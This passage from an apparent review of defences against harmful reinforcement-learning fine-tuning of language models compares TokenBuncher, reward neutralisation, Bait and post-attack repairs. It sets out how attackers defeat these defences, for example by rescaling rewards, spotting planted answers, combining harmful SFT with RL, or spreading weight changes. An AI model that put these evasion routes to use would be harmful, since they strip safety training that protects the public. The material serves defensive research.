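where the random weights $z_v$ add up to one and $\eta$ is 0.01. The target gives the refusal token 99% of the probability and scatters the remaining 1% at random over the rest of the vocabulary. Without this step, the tokens that begin a harmful answer stay ahead of the other alternatives and take over as soon as the refusal weakens. With it, probability that leaves the refusal goes largely to nonsense. A model that matched the target exactly would put a stray token into about 40% of 50-token refusals, but the entropy training pulls the other way, and Feng and colleagues report that refusals stay coherent.

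Three defended models each gave unsafe answers at most 2% of the time after attacks with any of four reinforcement-learning algorithms. With four earlier defences designed for harmful SFT, including Booster, between 27% and 86% of answers were unsafe. On hard questions that require expert knowledge for a harmful purpose, the defended 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered about 8% correctly after the attack, compared with 65% for the undefended model and 15% for the original. The defence lowered that model's GSM8K score by less than two points, and the model still answered 96% of a set of harmless prompts that look risky, down from 98%.

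The protection weakened on prompts unlike those in the defence's training data. When the attack used requests hidden in role play and invented scenarios, about 14% of the answers to the test requests were unsafe. Adding a tenth of those prompts to the defence data brought the rate back below 1%, but this requires the developer to anticipate the style of attack.

SFT is the more serious gap in TokenBuncher's defence. When a model is very certain to refuse, its sampled answers differ too little for reinforcement learning to work well, but SFT makes its largest updates because the harmful tokens are so unlikely. Feng and colleagues found that harmful SFT followed by reinforcement learning could bring harmful answers back, though the model lost some general ability. They increased that loss by adding SEAM, a defence that makes a model lose its abilities under harmful SFT. TokenBuncher therefore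 suits a service where users can train only by reward. If the weights are released, attackers can choose among several training methods, and TokenBuncher protects against only one of them.

#### Leaving nothing to reward

*Fight Fire with Fire* (Cao, 2025) proposes reward neutralisation, a defence that makes refusals as short and uninformative as possible. It trains the model with GRPO on 60 to 80 harmful prompts from one area. A curt refusal earns the highest reward, and any explanation or technical detail lowers it, even if the model still refuses. When an attacker later trains the model with their own reward, no answer in the group should be more useful for harm than the others.

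Cao tested three models on 20 new prompts in each of two areas, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. After 200 steps of training with a harmful reward, the undefended models scored 7.3 to 9.0 on a ten-point scale of harm, while the defended ones scored 0.0 to 2.0. However, the defended Qwen model's score rose from 0.1 after 50 steps to 1.5 after 100 and 2.0 after 200, so a longer attack might have raised it further.

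The theory assumes that the expected reward stays low whatever reward the attacker picks, which the training cannot guarantee. Even then, a low reward stops learning only if it is the same for every answer. In one published example, the defended model's reply after the attack was "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved", so a low harm score can reflect a broken model as well as a refusal. Cao reports no test of ordinary usefulness, and the reward discourages the explanations and lawful alternatives that make a refusal helpful to an honest user.

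#### Probing the user's reward

If the provider runs the training, it can test the reward directly. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, do this by planting known harmful answers. The provider keeps a separate model that complies with harmful requests. When the model in training writes 24 answers to a prompt, the provider replaces six of them with answers from the harmful model and sends the whole group to the user's reward function, without marking which are which. It then computes

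$$\delta=\bar r_{\text{planted}}-\bar r_{\text{own}},$$

the average reward of the planted answers minus that of the model's own. If $\delta$ is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of every reward in the group. The planted answers never enter the training itself.

Suppose a reward gives the planted answers 8 on average and the model's own 1.5. Then $\delta$ is 6.5, and after the reversal the model learns to avoid whatever the user scored highly. A legitimate reward for solving a puzzle might give the planted answers 0 and the model's own 0.6, so $\delta$ is negative and training continues as the user intended.

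Early in training, the provider wrongly reversed the rewards in about 75% of the legitimate groups. This did little damage because the model was failing the task, so nearly all its answers scored zero, and reversing equal rewards changes nothing. But the user's rewards in these tests came from simple right-or-wrong checks. With graded rewards, answers rarely tie, and a wrongful reversal could train the model to give worse answers. That could happen whenever the harmful model is better at the user's task than the model in training.

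In the main tests, 20% of the prompts were harmful and the rest came from three tasks for AI agents: a card arithmetic game, household chores in a text world, and online shopping. Averaged over the tasks, the harmful score was 49.7 without a defence and 14.5 with Bait, while task accuracy was 68.0% without a defence and 68.6% with Bait. Bait worked best on the card game, where it returned the model to its starting level of harm. On the shopping task, the harmful score was still 22.0, with a standard deviation of 14.0 across three runs. The same judge model supplied the harmful reward and the final harm scores, so the undefended score may partly reflect training on that judge's ratings.

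A user who knows about Bait can try to spot the planted answers and give them low rewards. Huang and colleagues tested an attack that penalised the answers with the highest harmful scores. It raised the share of harmful groups that escaped detection from about 5% to as much as 31%, but it hardly increased the harm, because the user also penalised the model's own harmful answers. The harmful score under this attack was 6.2 with six planted answers and 13.7 with only one. Other ways of recognising the planted answers remain untested. The defence added 4% to training time and 47% to the memory needed on each GPU.

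Bait evaluates the reward itself, so it does not need a classifier to catch each harmful answer. For the same reason, it would probably miss a reward that neither favours nor penalises harmful answers. The factual-question reward that made Yang and colleagues' search agents less safe does not favour harmful answers, so Bait would not intervene.

A Safe-RLHF cost model could cover that case, because the provider can subtract $\lambda C$ from the user's reward whatever the user intended. A fixed $\lambda$ would be easy to defeat. If a harmful answer has a cost 4 higher than a refusal and a user reward 10 higher, $\lambda$ must exceed 2.5 for the refusal to score higher. A user could raise that threshold to 25 by multiplying every reward by ten. Safe-RLHF's adjustable $\lambda$ could rise to match, provided the harmful prompts had their own cost limit. The main experiments in *TokenBuncher*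 and *Bait* do not include this combination.

### Repair by reversing the reward

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *HarmRLVR*, rewarded two models for refusing harmful prompts. In the model without dedicated safety training, the share of answers with the highest harm rating fell from 29.05% to 0.36%. In the other model, which they had deliberately misaligned, the share fell only from 96.86% to 96.48%, while usefulness dropped from 7.73 to 2.73 out of 10.

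The last harm rate cannot be exact. Liu and colleagues also report that the model's answers had an average rating of 4.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, so at most 92% of them can have received a 5. Both figures still show that the repair failed.

The most likely explanation is that the misaligned model gave almost no safe answers to reinforce. If each answer independently gets the highest harm rating with the probabilities above, all four answers in a group get that rating 88% of the time for the misaligned model and less than 1% of the time for the other. The rewards in such a group are equal, so the model learns nothing from it. The same effect protects a model under TokenBuncher, but here it hinders the provider.

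Groups with identical rewards leave the model unchanged, so the loss of usefulness must come from groups whose rewards differed. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produce the same update as 0, 0, 0 and 1. An answer that was only slightly less harmful than the others, perhaps because it was vague or confused, would be reinforced as strongly as one that was much less harmful. With little to keep the model near its original behaviour, many such updates could make it worse at everything. A continuous cost model, as in Safe-RLHF, would produce fewer ties, but it could still reinforce vague answers.

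The two models also differed in their original training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shortage of safe answers. Applying the same repair to one model at several levels of damage would test the explanation. Supplying the missing refusals would also test it, for example by instructing the model to refuse when sampling its answers, as *ThinkSafe* does. The DPO repairs by Zhang and colleagues fit the explanation, because their training data contained preferred answers that the damaged model did not have to produce.

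Other repairs avoid sampling by using the original model as a guide. Gong and colleagues trained damaged models to represent 50 harmful prompts as the original model did, and report that this restored refusals even after repeated rounds of damage and repair. Lee and colleagues removed the two largest components of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights. This restored refusals in four models whose attention layers alone had been briefly fine-tuned, but on Llama-3.1-8B an attacker defeated it by spreading the change over more components. A provider can use either method on models it hosts, because it still has the original weights and decides which version users can reach.
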